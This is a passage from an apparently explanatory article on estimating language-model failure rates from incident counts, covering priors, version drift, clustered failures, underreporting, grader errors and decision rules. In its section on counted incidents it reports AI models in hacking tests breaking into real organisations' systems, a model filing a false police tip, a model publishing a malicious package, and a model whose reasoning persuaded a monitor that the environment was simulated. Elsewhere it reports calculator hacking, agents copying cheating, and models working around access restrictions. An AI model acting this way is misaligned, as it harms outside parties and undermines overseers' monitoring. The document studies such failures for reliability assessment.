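| Basic Python (MBPP) | 3% | 44.0% | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| Data-science Python (DS-1000) | 12% | 49.0% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
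| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 41% | 89.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| High-school reading tests (RACE-H) | 44% | 82.0% | 55.2% | 84.0% | 85.9% |

In the main experiments, a and b range from 1 to 12 and c and d from 1 to 25. The expected success probability therefore ranges from 8% to 92%, and the expected strength from 0.04 to 25 tasks.

The researchers then varied the weight on the high-school tests within the reasoning domain from 10% to 90%. The estimates for Sonnet 4.5 barely changed, but those for GPT-4o fell sharply. The accuracies in the table imply that Sonnet's failure probability in this domain rises from 11% to 15%, while GPT-4o's rises from 13% to 41%. As in the calculation example, GPT-4o's failure probability more than triples without any change in the model.

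The paper's ranking of the models is less trustworthy. It puts GPT-4o second overall, but the listed accuracies and weights put GPT-4o last, at 68%, while the other three models score between 80% and 81%.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also ran simulations with a known overall success probability of 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated tasks and the correct operational profile, the posterior medians ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, while the 90% intervals together spanned 54.5% to 61.0%, so chance mattered much more than the choice of prior. With ten times as many tasks, two of the three reported ranges of medians lie entirely below the 90% intervals for the same analyses, which is impossible. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the method beats its rivals.

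The priors would matter more for rare failures. At the production rate for calculator hacking, 1,900 turns would contain 0.7 incidents on average, so the ranges for c and d would largely determine how much data from one context affects the estimate for another.

HIP-LLM also predicts the chance of completing several future tasks without a failure, by raising the average success probability to the power of the number of tasks. The formula assumes that each task is drawn independently from the operational profile, but users tend to stay in one context. Suppose half of GPT-4o's users ask only yes-or-no reading questions and the other half only take high-school reading tests. The formula gives a 4% chance of ten correct answers in a row. The average across users is actually 19%, because the first group gets ten in a row 39% of the time and the second almost never does.

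The main limits, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge, are that they use test-set sizes in place of real usage data and that their model applies only when each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. It doesn't cover long conversations or agents.

### Drift within a version and between versions

Even within one context, a developer can't assume that the failure rate stays constant. Williams and colleagues compared weekly production rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For the median category of failure, the rate varied more within a single deployment than between successive deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger than the variation within one.

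The researchers caution that they also updated the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and made other adjustments while a version was in service. A "deployment" in this comparison is therefore a system that changed over time. Some of the weekly variation is also probably noise, because the counts are small. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations spread over 14 weeks. At GPT-5's rate for hateful content, 11.4 per 100,000, a typical week's sample would contain fewer than two incidents. By chance alone, about one week in five would have none and one in twelve would have four or more.

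Williams and colleagues conclude that future simulations might do better with prompts from the most recent traffic. For a developer updating a prior, the result suggests that the version number is only a rough guide to when the failure rate changed.

Changes between versions can still be large. The rate for hateful content was 11.4 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. Suppose a developer had pooled the first three, with 200,000 conversations each, to form a prior for the fourth. The pooled rate is 22.4, and a gamma prior with the weight of all 600,000 conversations has a 95% interval from 18.8 to 26.3. The interval is narrow because pooling estimates the average rate precisely, but none of the four versions had a rate inside it.

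Restarting from nothing at each release avoids this error but throws away useful data. If a developer released an update every two weeks and inspected 20,000 turns of each version, the 95% upper limit would still be 15 failures per 100,000 turns after a year with no failures. Pooling the year's 520,000 turns would give a limit of 0.6 per 100,000. The right limit depends on how much versions differ, which neither approach accounts for.

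### Carrying evidence across an update

The power prior is a compromise between discarding data from earlier versions and counting it in full. At each release, the developer multiplies the accumulated failures and exposure by a discount factor before adding new data. With a discount factor of one half and 200,000 turns per version, the prior strength approaches 200,000 turns as releases accumulate.

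For hateful content, even that discount is too small. The prior for GPT-5.4 would have a mean of 22.7 and a standard deviation of 3.6, so the actual rate of 39.0 would be more than four standard deviations away. The developer could instead match the prior to the spread of past rates, as with past forecast errors. The three earlier rates have a standard deviation of 13.9, which corresponds to a prior strength of about 12,000 turns, or 2% of the data. The prior's 95% interval then runs from about 4 to 56 and includes all four versions' rates. Since three versions give a poor estimate of the spread, using a range of prior strengths is safer than using one.

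Conservative Bayesian inference uses the old record differently, through a stated belief about how the new version compares with the old one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a line of work that began in 2020 with Littlewood and colleagues, who considered a system that replaces an older one, or moves to a new environment, when evidence suggests that it is no more likely to fail than before. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) examined how much such predictions depend on the prior.

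It is risky to assume that an updated language model is no worse than the last version. Williams and colleagues list rates for nine kinds of disallowed content across three updates, and the rate rose in 14 of the 27 comparisons. A weaker assumption, that the new rate is at most four times the old one, held in 25 of the 27.

Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the old version's rate was at most 1.25 per 100,000, and 90% confident that the new rate is at most four times the old. The chances that these beliefs are wrong are at most 5% and 10%, so the developer can be at least 85% confident that the new rate is at most 5 per 100,000, whether or not the two beliefs are independent. Under the worst-case formula from Zhao and colleagues' study of autonomous vehicles, about 12,000 turns without an incident would then give 95% confidence that the new rate is below 15 per 100,000, compared with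 20,000 turns under the rule of three.

The saving is modest, but the developer has to defend only two beliefs and can check the second against past updates. The saving disappears quickly if the second belief is weak. If the developer holds that belief with 50% confidence, the two beliefs together guarantee only 45% confidence that the new rate is at most 5.

### Tracking a rate that keeps moving

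Discounting at each release requires the developer to know when the system changed. A latent-state model avoids this requirement by treating the risk as a hidden quantity that changes all the time. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes such a model for deployed AI systems, with one fast-changing state for the interaction between the system and its surroundings and three slow-changing states for risks from the data, the hardware and the model. CENTRY predicts the next interaction, measures how surprising the actual one was, updates its estimates of the hidden states, and restricts any component that exceeds its risk budget.

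The basic idea is clearest in the simplest version that Banerjee and Raju analyse, with a single hidden state z:

next z = a·z + b + random change

observation = w·z + noise

If z never changed, enough observations would make its estimate as precise as the developer liked. When z keeps moving, old observations go out of date and the uncertainty levels off above zero. For example, let a = 0.9, w = 1, the variance of the noise be 1, and the variance of the random change be 0.1. Banerjee and Raju's formula then gives a final variance of 0.215, about what five observations of a fixed state would achieve. In the gamma model for a constant rate, the uncertainty keeps shrinking as observations accumulate, so the intervals become too narrow when the rate moves.

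The paper's other theorems need stronger assumptions. One bounds the average time it takes to detect a lasting rise in risk, but it assumes that the size of the new drift is known and used in the model from the moment the change begins. A developer facing an unexplained burst of incidents does not know that size. The strongest results on learning assume an environment that is stationary or changes slowly, and the results on containing a risk assume that the interventions work. Banerjee and Raju say repeatedly that developers must check such conditions for each deployment. They also say that developers may not be able to tell from behaviour alone how much of the risk comes from the data, the hardware or the model.

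CENTRY therefore shows that one can build a coherent model of risk that changes over time and prove what follows from its assumptions. The theorems don't establish that this model can track the failure rate of a deployed language model. The simple version also assumes normally distributed noise, which is a poor fit for small incident counts such as zero, one or seven. For such counts, a discounted gamma prior is a more practical way to give old data less weight.

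### Failures that come in runs

The Poisson model assumes that incidents are independent. But copies of one model share its faults, so a single cause, such as a broken search tool, can make many conversations fail within minutes. An error early in a conversation can also lead to others later.

The statistician Jerome Klotz proposed a simple model of such runs in 1973. It has two parameters: the overall failure probability p, and the probability r that a failure is followed by another failure. To keep the overall probability at p, a success must be followed by a failure with probability

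(1 − r)·p / (1 − p)

If r equals p, the outcomes are independent. If r is larger, failures cluster in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − r). If r is smaller, failures and successes alternate more often than they would if they were independent.

In the early window of 20,000 turns, clustering makes both high counts and clean windows much more common:

| Average run | Chance of 7 or more incidents at the forecast rate of 1.7 | Chance of no incidents at the production rate of 35.2 |
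|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 1 in 13 million | 0.09% |
| 2 | 1 in 260 | 3% |
| 5 | 1 in 55 | 24% |
| 10 | 1 in 56 | 49% |

Seven incidents are overwhelming evidence against the forecast if they are independent, but only moderate evidence if they tend to come in runs of five. A window with no incidents provides almost no evidence when runs average ten, because half of all windows would have none even at the production rate.

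The developer can examine the incidents to see which case applies. Seven incidents from seven unrelated users on different days are hard to explain as one run. Live traffic includes thousands of simultaneous conversations, so "followed by" also needs a definition. It might refer to order within a conversation, within one user's account, or among the requests that reach one search server. Williams and colleagues graded only the final turn of each conversation, so a run within a conversation could add at most one incident to their counts, though a tool outage could still affect many conversations.

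One repair is to use a larger unit than the turn, for example by counting conversations or user accounts with at least one failure. Another is to give the data less weight. When rare failures come in runs that average two failures, the variance of the count is about three times the Poisson value, so the developer could divide both the incidents and the exposure by three, which leaves the observed rate at 35 per 100,000. With the running example's set of priors, the posterior means after seven incidents then range from 2.1 to 17.0 per 100,000, instead of 4.1 to 25.0.

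Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to test how dependence affects HIP-LLM by asking 300 yes-or-no questions in one session, where the model could see all its earlier answers. To represent stronger dependence, they raised the assumed success probability from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945, and the estimates rose smoothly. But raising that probability changes the average rate and leaves the outcomes independent, so the test can't show whether the intervals are too narrow when failures cluster.

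### When clean tests lower confidence

A developer may be unsure whether failures cluster at all. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, account for this doubt by applying conservative Bayesian inference to the Klotz model. An assessor states the probability that failures are positively dependent, and the method finds the worst prior consistent with it. If that probability is above zero, confidence in the system rises at first, then falls towards zero as more tests succeed.

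The reason is that the assessor hasn't ruled out r = 1, the extreme case in which the first success guarantees that all later tests succeed, even when p is high. A long clean record is then just as likely as a single success. But for a system with a low but nonzero failure probability, a clean record becomes steadily less likely as it gets longer.

The running example shows the same pattern. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that the rate is at most 5 per 100,000 turns, and wants to know how confident they can be that it is below 8.7. The table compares the case where they are certain that failures are independent with the case where they have a 1% doubt about it.

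| Turns without an incident | Worst-case confidence if failures are independent | The same, with a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 93% |
| 50,000 | 98% | 87% |
| 100,000 | 99.7% | 38% |

The last figure is a lower bound, and few developers would take it as their actual opinion. It depends on a worst-case prior in which the good system has a rate of exactly 5, so 100,000 clean turns would be surprising even from that system. Still, a developer who sees a very clean record should check for other explanations. Salako and Zhao mention tests that were too easy and a checking procedure that missed failures. A developer could plant known failures in the traffic to see whether the graders catch them.

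Salako and Zhao extend the method to assessors with weaker prior beliefs and to tests with some failures. In one example, 100,000 tests succeed and the assessor doesn't believe the software could be perfect. If the assessor assumes the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.000047. If they instead allow a 0.35% probability that the tests are positively dependent, the bound rises to 0.1, more than 2,000 times higher. The effect is much smaller if the software might contain no faults, since perfect software would also produce a clean record. Fault-free software is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system but not for a language model.

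A few failures can help, because a mixture of successes and failures rules out r = 1. Confidence can then approach certainty as more tests succeed, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests required, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor began with at least as much confidence in positive dependence as in the system's quality, the worst-case confidence is zero after any number of tests.

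In the Klotz model, p and r are constant, so it can't represent an update that adds or removes faults, as Salako and Zhao point out. It also can't represent failures that are more common at certain times of day. A developer who uses it has to deal with versions and contexts separately.

### Failures that spread

In the Klotz model, each outcome depends only on the one before it. AI agents that work together can also influence one another. Suppose that agents in a network can get credit for a task by cheating and tend to copy their neighbours, so that 40% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheat, compared with 2% of the others.

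These two figures work like the rates for two contexts. If 5% of agents have a cheating neighbour, 4% of all agents cheat, and if half of them do, 21% cheat. But here every new cheat increases the share of agents with a cheating neighbour. Tests of single agents would measure only the 2% rate, not the 40%, however many agents were tested. For such systems, the sensible unit of exposure is a whole run of the network. A run with hundreds of agents then counts as one observation, so the developer needs many runs to learn how often cheating spreads.

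### A constant rate and a moving one

Every prior in the conjugate sets, however weak, assumes that the failure rate is constant throughout the data. Widening the ranges for y0 and n0 allows more possible values for that rate, but still doesn't let it change.

Suppose the calculator-hacking rate is 1.7 per 100,000 turns for the first 350,000 turns, and an update then raises it to 35.2 for the next 350,000. The developer would see about 6 incidents before the update and 123 after it. With the same priors as before, the posterior means run from 14.6 to 18.2, and the 95% intervals together run from about 12 to 22. The system never had a rate in that range. The bounds are fairly narrow because 700,000 turns outweigh nearly any prior in the set, so the estimate looks precise even though it is far from the current rate of 35.2.

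In this example the forecast was right until the update, but the total count still conflicts with it. Seven incidents in an early window are ambiguous in the same way. The forecast may have been wrong from the start, usage may have shifted, someone may have edited the system prompt, or one fault may have caused several incidents. Each explanation calls for a different response, but the bounds are the same whichever is true. The developer should therefore sort the incidents by context, by date and version, and by user or shared tool before widening or reweighting the priors. With only seven incidents, sorting will often be inconclusive, but it can reveal a single outage or a faulty update, which no choice of prior would.

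## Incident counts with missing reports and unknown exposure

In the running example, graders check every turn in the window, so the developer knows both the number of incidents and the number of turns. Most incident counts include only the failures that someone noticed and reported, and they are seldom published with a figure for how much the system was used. Missing reports and unknown usage both affect the estimated failure rate, and a set of priors for the rate doesn't account for either.

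### How a failure becomes a counted incident

A failure is counted only if someone notices it, judges it to be a failure, reports it and attributes it to a version of the system. Several 2026 disclosures by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how failures can go uncounted.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a simulated network. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar case, and found all three by the next day. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth intrusion,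 from January. Its first search had missed this one because the search left out some transcripts of runs with internet access.

A less serious incident went unreported for nearly as long. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it. The police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them.

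The classification of an incident can also change. In July, Anthropic considered the three intrusions closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September, after a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had been misaligned. That change would have raised a tally of misalignment incidents even without any new incidents.

The count also depends on the unit being counted. The four intrusions involved four models and seven test runs, and four of those runs were by Claude Opus 4.7. Each model has one incident, but counting runs makes Opus 4.7 look four times as bad as each of the others. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, so counting affected systems would change the ranking again.

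### Totals that don't measure exposure

Anthropic did publish the totals it reviewed, which were 141,006 runs for the July report and about 481 million transcripts for the September one. Six affected runs out of 141,006 is 4.3 per 100,000, nearly 3,000 times the rate of seven out of 481 million, which is 0.0015 per 100,000.

Neither figure is a failure rate, because a usable denominator would count only the runs in which a model was instructed to attack something and had an open connection. The smaller total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but a run without a live connection could not have produced an intrusion. The larger total includes many tests unrelated to hacking.

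A count from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, does have a denominator. The institute gave Mythos 5 a similar hacking task and deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. A uniform prior gives a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%.

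Even this figure is weak evidence about public use, because the testers had asked the model to break into a system and had switched off its cyber safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody instructs the model to conduct a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less severe behaviour, such as submitting sensitive forms and working around access restrictions. It presents these cases as examples, so readers cannot calculate a rate from them.

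### Public databases and reporting duties

The best-known public lists are the AI Incident Database, which groups news reports about the same event and records the alleged developer, deployer and victims, and the AIAAIC repository, which also covers controversies about AI systems. Both depend largely on events already made public, and press reports rarely include how much a system was used before it failed.

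Legal reporting duties can reveal failures that the press never covers, but they apply only to severe ones. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, generally within 15 days. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The California report must state the date, why the incident qualifies, what happened and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to state the exposure. Both deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a report filed months after the failure can still be on time. Calculator hacking would almost never qualify under either law.

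*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collects 50 incidents and classifies 53% of the publicly documented ones as "silent", meaning that no alert fired and someone found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user complaint. The data can't show what share of all failures monitoring catches, because Bajaj drew the public cases from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and press reports. The list therefore leaves out failures that nobody discovered and minor ones that a monitor caught within minutes.

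The percentage is also weaker than it looks:

- Only 36 of the 50 incidents are public. Bajaj wrote the other 14 as composites of company experience, although the abstract describes all 50 as real.
- Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of evaluation, a category that is silent by definition. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%.
- A second annotator agreed with Bajaj on all 20 incidents they both classified, but they compared only the category of failure. Nobody else checked which incidents were silent.
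- One source is the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software from 1999 that few people would call AI.

Bajaj also proposes a "failure budget", which accounts for exposure by dividing severity-weighted failures by the number of requests. In the worked example, the paper says a credit system with 5 weighted failures in 100,000 requests has used 50% of its budget, but its own formula gives 5%. The budget counts only observed failures, so a system with poor monitoring will appear healthy. The dataset is still useful because it shows that detection times vary, with a median of 2 hours for infrastructure failures and 720 hours for evaluation failures. The share of failures that gets reported may therefore differ by type.

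### Updating on a share of the failures

Suppose each failure has a probability r of entering the count, independently of the others. The number of reported failures then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ·r·t, and the posterior mean for a gamma prior becomes

(n0·y0 + s)/(n0 + r·t)

The developer updates as before but multiplies the exposure by r. If one failure in five gets reported, 20,000 turns count as 4,000.

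If the seven incidents in the running example had come from user reports, r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. The lower bound on the posterior mean stays at 4.1 per 100,000 turns, because it assumes full reporting, but the upper bound rises from 25.0 to 53.6. The combined 95% intervals widen from 1.9–46 to 1.9–98.

The next table assumes that reports keep arriving at about 35 per 100,000 turns.

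| Turns in use | Reported incidents | Posterior means if r = 1 | Upper ÷ lower | Posterior means if r is 0.2 to 1 | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 7 | 4.1 to 25.0 | 6.1 | 4.1 to 53.6 | 13.1 |
| 100,000 | 35 | 12.3 to 32.3 | 2.6 | 12.3 to 118 | 9.6 |
| 700,000 | 246 | 27.6 to 34.7 | 1.3 | 27.6 to 164 | 6.0 |
| 7,000,000 | 2,464 | 34.3 to 35.2 | 1.03 | 34.3 to 175 | 5.1 |

The bounds converge with full reporting, but when r is unknown, the ratio between them never falls below five. The number of reports depends on λ and r only through their product, so a failure rate of 35 with full reporting and a rate of 175 with one failure in five reported give the same probability to any series of reports. More reports improve the estimate of the product but can't separate the two factors. Even if r is given a probability distribution instead of a range, the estimate of λ will still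 depend on that distribution, however much data arrives.

Missing reports can also hide a conflict with the forecast. Users may well not notice calculator hacking, since the answer they receive can be correct. If they reported one case in 21 at the production rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns, reports would arrive at the forecast rate of 1.7 and the forecast would look accurate. Underreporting also makes a window without reports weaker evidence of a low failure rate. If users report a fifth of cases (r = 0.2), the rule of three gives an upper limit of 75 per 100,000 after 20,000 turns without a report, instead of 15. At the production rate, 24% of 20,000-turn windows would produce no reports, compared with 0.09% under full reporting.

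Unknown exposure causes the same problem, because the formula uses only the product r·t. If the developer knew of seven incidents but knew nothing about r·t, the posterior mean could be anything from 0 to 75, and the upper limit of 75 would come from the weakest prior in the set rather than the data.

Reporting delays temporarily lower r. Suppose every failure is eventually reported, and the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 81 days, the time it took the Philadelphia police to hear about the false tip. At the end of a two-week window, the developer would know about only 8% of the failures in that window. A year later, they would know about 99%. The developer should therefore group incidents by when the failure happened rather than when it was reported, and use a higher r for older windows.

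The reporting share r can also change suddenly. Anthropic's count of intrusions went from zero to three within two days because it started looking for them. A developer who treated r as constant would wrongly conclude that the model had suddenly got worse.

### Estimating the reporting share

To estimate r, the developer can audit a random sample of all turns and count how many of the failures found had already been reported. If graders check 40,000 turns and find 35 failures, 14 of which users had reported, the estimate of r is 0.4, and a uniform prior gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.56. For the 700,000-turn window in the table, using this range for r would tighten the bounds from 27.6–164 to about 42–128.

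The audit also measures the failure rate directly. Thirty-five failures in 40,000 turns is 87.5 per 100,000, with a classical 95% interval from about 61 to 122. This interval is narrower than the corrected bounds and requires no user reports. Estimating r is more useful when the developer wants to keep interpreting reports between audits. r is hardest to estimate for rare failures. At a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, an audit of 40,000 turns would find no failures about half the time, leaving nothing to compare with the reports.

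A second search can give a rough estimate of r without a random sample. Anthropic's first search found three of the four intrusions found by the wider one, which suggests an r of about 0.75. With only four cases, a uniform prior gives a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.95, and any intrusion that both searches missed would lower the true share.

### Grader errors

Graders make mistakes in both directions. Let f be the number of correct turns they wrongly flag per 100,000. When failures are rare, the expected number of flagged turns is about

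(r·λ + f)·t

where r is now the share of failures that the graders catch. If a grader wrongly flags one correct turn in 10,000, then f = 10, which is six times the forecast failure rate. In the early window, about two of the seven incidents would be false alarms. If f could be anything from 0 to 10 and r anything from 0.2 to 1, a long record of 35 flags per 100,000 turns would be compatible with failure rates from 25 to 175.

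A person can correct false alarms by re-reading the seven flagged turns in an afternoon, but missed failures are much harder to find because they are scattered among the other 19,993 turns. If someone re-read 1,000 of those and found no failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate of missed failures would be 300 per 100,000 turns, which is far too high to be useful.

Misses are not always random either. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the intrusions it had investigated. They would have missed Mythos 5's intrusion, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. A developer who estimated r from ordinary failures would overestimate how often the monitor catches failures like this one.

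Before correcting the production rate for missed failures, the developer should also check whether the forecast undercounts failures. If the same graders check the simulation and the production traffic, as in Williams and colleagues' study, and miss the same share of failures in both, the forecast and the production rate are too low by the same factor. Dividing only the production rate by r would then exaggerate the forecast's error.

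### Records that leave out the type of failure

A log can record every failure but omit important information, such as the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026) study the effect of this omission in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They examine a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a miss).

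The assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference. In the example, they are 90% confident before operation that the monitor fails at most 1.09 times in 10 billion decisions, and certain that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10^(−15). They want 95% confidence in a slightly looser bound. The missing labels make no difference as long as there are no failures.

Suppose the analysis gives 95% confidence in the monitor after about 900 billion decisions without a failure, and the monitor then fails once. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, the analysis requires about 9 billion more decisions without a failure to restore that confidence. If the log records the type, for example a false alarm, the analysis requires about 10 trillion more, roughly 1,000 times as many.

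The extra information makes the assessor more cautious because the worst-case prior can make nearly all of a good monitor's failures misses. A false alarm from a good monitor then has a probability of only 10^(−15), so one false alarm is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. If the failure isn't labelled as a miss or a false alarm, a good monitor could have produced it either way, and the evidence against the monitor is much weaker.

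An assessor who takes the worst case over priors may therefore believe the result is conservative when it is too optimistic. The guarantee holds only for the data as recorded, and a more detailed record of the same events can justify less confidence. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible combination of failure types and reporting the lowest. For two unlabelled failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

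The size of the gap depends partly on the lower limit of 10^(−15). If that limit is raised a thousandfold, the paper's formula still gives a requirement of about 6 trillion decisions. But if the assessor sets a minimum only for the total, not for each type, a single labelled failure permanently reduces the worst-case confidence to zero.

Salako and Muhammad don't model missing reports, but a developer can treat them the same way, by calculating the result for every plausible r and keeping the worst one. In the running example, if r might be as low as 0.2, the 95% bound from conservative Bayesian inference after a window without incidents would rise from 8.7 to 23.7 per 100,000 turns.

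## Deciding when the bounds are wide

After seven incidents in 20,000 turns, the developer in the running example has to decide whether to keep the browser tool live or withdraw it. Suppose losing the tool would harm users as much as 20 calculator-hacking failures per 100,000 turns. The developer should then keep the tool if the expected failure rate is below 20 per 100,000 turns and withdraw it if the rate is higher.

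With a single prior that fully trusts the simulation, the posterior mean is 4.7, so the developer keeps the tool. With the rectangular set of priors, the posterior means range from 4.1 to 25.0, and whether the developer should keep or withdraw the tool depends on which prior in the set is used.

Comparing the posterior mean with 20 is right only if every failure is equally bad. If 20 were a hard limit, such as one in a contract, the developer would need the probability that the rate exceeds it. That probability ranges from almost zero to 68% across the set, so a hard limit doesn't determine the choice either.

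### Rules for choosing with a set of distributions

Troffaes (2018) compares the main decision rules in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. Under the worst-case rule, which statisticians call Γ-maximin, the developer picks the option whose worst expected result is best. Keeping the tool has an expected cost of 4.1 at best and 25.0 at worst, while withdrawing it costs 20. The developer would therefore withdraw the tool under the worst-case rule and keep it under a best-case rule.

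Other rules only discard options. Under E-admissibility, an option is kept if it is the best choice for at least one distribution in the set. Under maximality, it is kept unless one alternative is better than it for every distribution in the set. The two rules always agree when there are only two options, and here they keep both.

E-admissibility and maximality can disagree when there are three options. Suppose the developer could also offer the tool to half of all users, and running two versions would be as bad as one extra failure per 100,000 turns. At an expected rate of λ, the loss from this option is λ/2 + 11. Keeping the tool for everyone has a smaller loss if λ is below 22, and withdrawing it has a smaller loss if λ is above 18, so offering it to half of users is never the best option and is not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because neither alternative has a smaller loss across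 the whole range from 4.1 to 25.0. But tossing a coin between keeping and withdrawing the tool would give an average loss of λ/2 + 10, which is always less than the loss from offering it to half of users. Troffaes gives an argument of this kind as an advantage of E-admissibility.

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) point out that the worst-case rule, maximality and E-admissibility all reduce to ordinary expected utility when the set contains one distribution. With larger sets, the three rules can lead to very different behaviour. The table shows how many incidents in 20,000 turns would make the developer withdraw the tool.

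| Rule | Incidents needed | Chance of withdrawal at a true rate of 5 | Chance at 35.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior (y0 = 1.7, n0 = 2) | 41 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Worst case over the set | 6 | 0.06% | 70% |
| Withdraw only if every prior agrees | 43 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The worst-case rule is less cautious than it sounds, because it takes the worst case over the priors, not over all possible failure rates. Before the window, the expected rate under every prior is 5 or less. At the production rate, the rule would leave the tool live after 30% of windows.

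### Waiting for more data

When the priors disagree, collecting more data can do more harm than withdrawing the tool. If incidents keep arriving at 35 per 100,000 turns, the lowest posterior mean passes 20 after about 253,000 turns in all. About 89 incidents will have occurred by then, 82 of them after the first window. Withdrawing the tool for those extra turns would have been as bad as 47 failures, so waiting is worse by the equivalent of 35 failures.

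That calculation assumes that graders inspect every turn. If they inspect one turn in 50, users will go through about 11.7 million more turns and 4,100 more failures before the lowest mean passes 20. Inspecting a larger share of the traffic would lead to far fewer failures. A developer that has served a million turns and graded 20,000 could grade another 233,000 from the logs without exposing anyone to further failures.

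Waiting until all the priors lead to the same decision also favours keeping the tool. It would take only 7,500 more turns without an incident to bring the highest posterior mean below 20, but 233,000 more turns at the higher rate to bring the lowest mean above 20. If the true rate is 35 and the developer checks continuously, there is a 15% chance that the highest mean will fall below 20 at some point. A developer who stops as soon as the priors lead to the same decision would then keep the tool by mistake. It is therefore sensible to set a maximum waiting time and decide what happens to the tool in the meantime.

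### Dependence on the ranges

Critics can object that the analyst chooses the width of the bounds. With a lowest prior strength of 0.5 instead of 0.1, for example, even the worst-case rule would keep the tool.

The objection is correct, but it applies to a single prior too, because the choice of that prior's strength also decides whether the tool stays in use. Using a set of priors at least shows that the decision depends on this choice.

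A related objection is that a single well-chosen prior always yields an answer, while a set of priors may leave the developer unable to decide. The objection is partly right. For example, the robust mixture prior's mean of 36 clearly supports withdrawing the tool, and a developer who can defend that prior should act on it.

The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that imprecise probabilities are irrational because they permit bad sequences of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives a version with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Someone who knows nothing about the coin may refuse each bet when it is offered, although accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. Some critics reply that certain decision rules for sets of probabilities forbid refusing both, and Elga has acknowledged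 this in an erratum. Others find it acceptable for a rule to permit both refusals. The practical lesson for a developer is to compare plans that cover several decisions, because someone who considers each bet separately can miss the guaranteed profit.

### When learning something widens the bounds

The method is designed to widen its bounds after surprising data. It is more troubling if the bounds widen whatever the data are. *Imprecise Probabilities* calls any such widening dilation, but *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) uses the word only when the new interval contains the old one after every possible observation.

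For example, suppose half of all flagged turns are real failures. A second grader confirms half of the flagged turns, but nobody has tested whether it confirms the right ones. Before the second grader's verdict, the probability that a flagged turn is a real failure is 50%. After either verdict, it could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the grader might be always right or always wrong. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) retells Walley's original example, which has the same structure but uses two tosses of a fair coin, where the second toss may depend on the first in any way.

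One defence of dilation imagines a group of people with different views about the second grader. They all start at 50% and disagree after the verdict, but none of them has reasoned badly. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, add that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories, so dilation isn't unique to imprecise probabilities. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) explores other updating rules that can narrow the bounds whatever happens. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* describes such narrowing as just as unsettling as dilation.

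The gamma set in the running example can't dilate in the strict sense, because a window without incidents lowers the expected failure rate under every prior and so lowers the upper bound. The distance between the bounds can still grow on average. If the true rate is 1.7, the expected width after 20,000 turns is about 4.2, compared with 4 before the window. After 100,000 turns it is about 2.8, so a larger window does narrow the bounds on average.

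### Updating every prior or planning ahead

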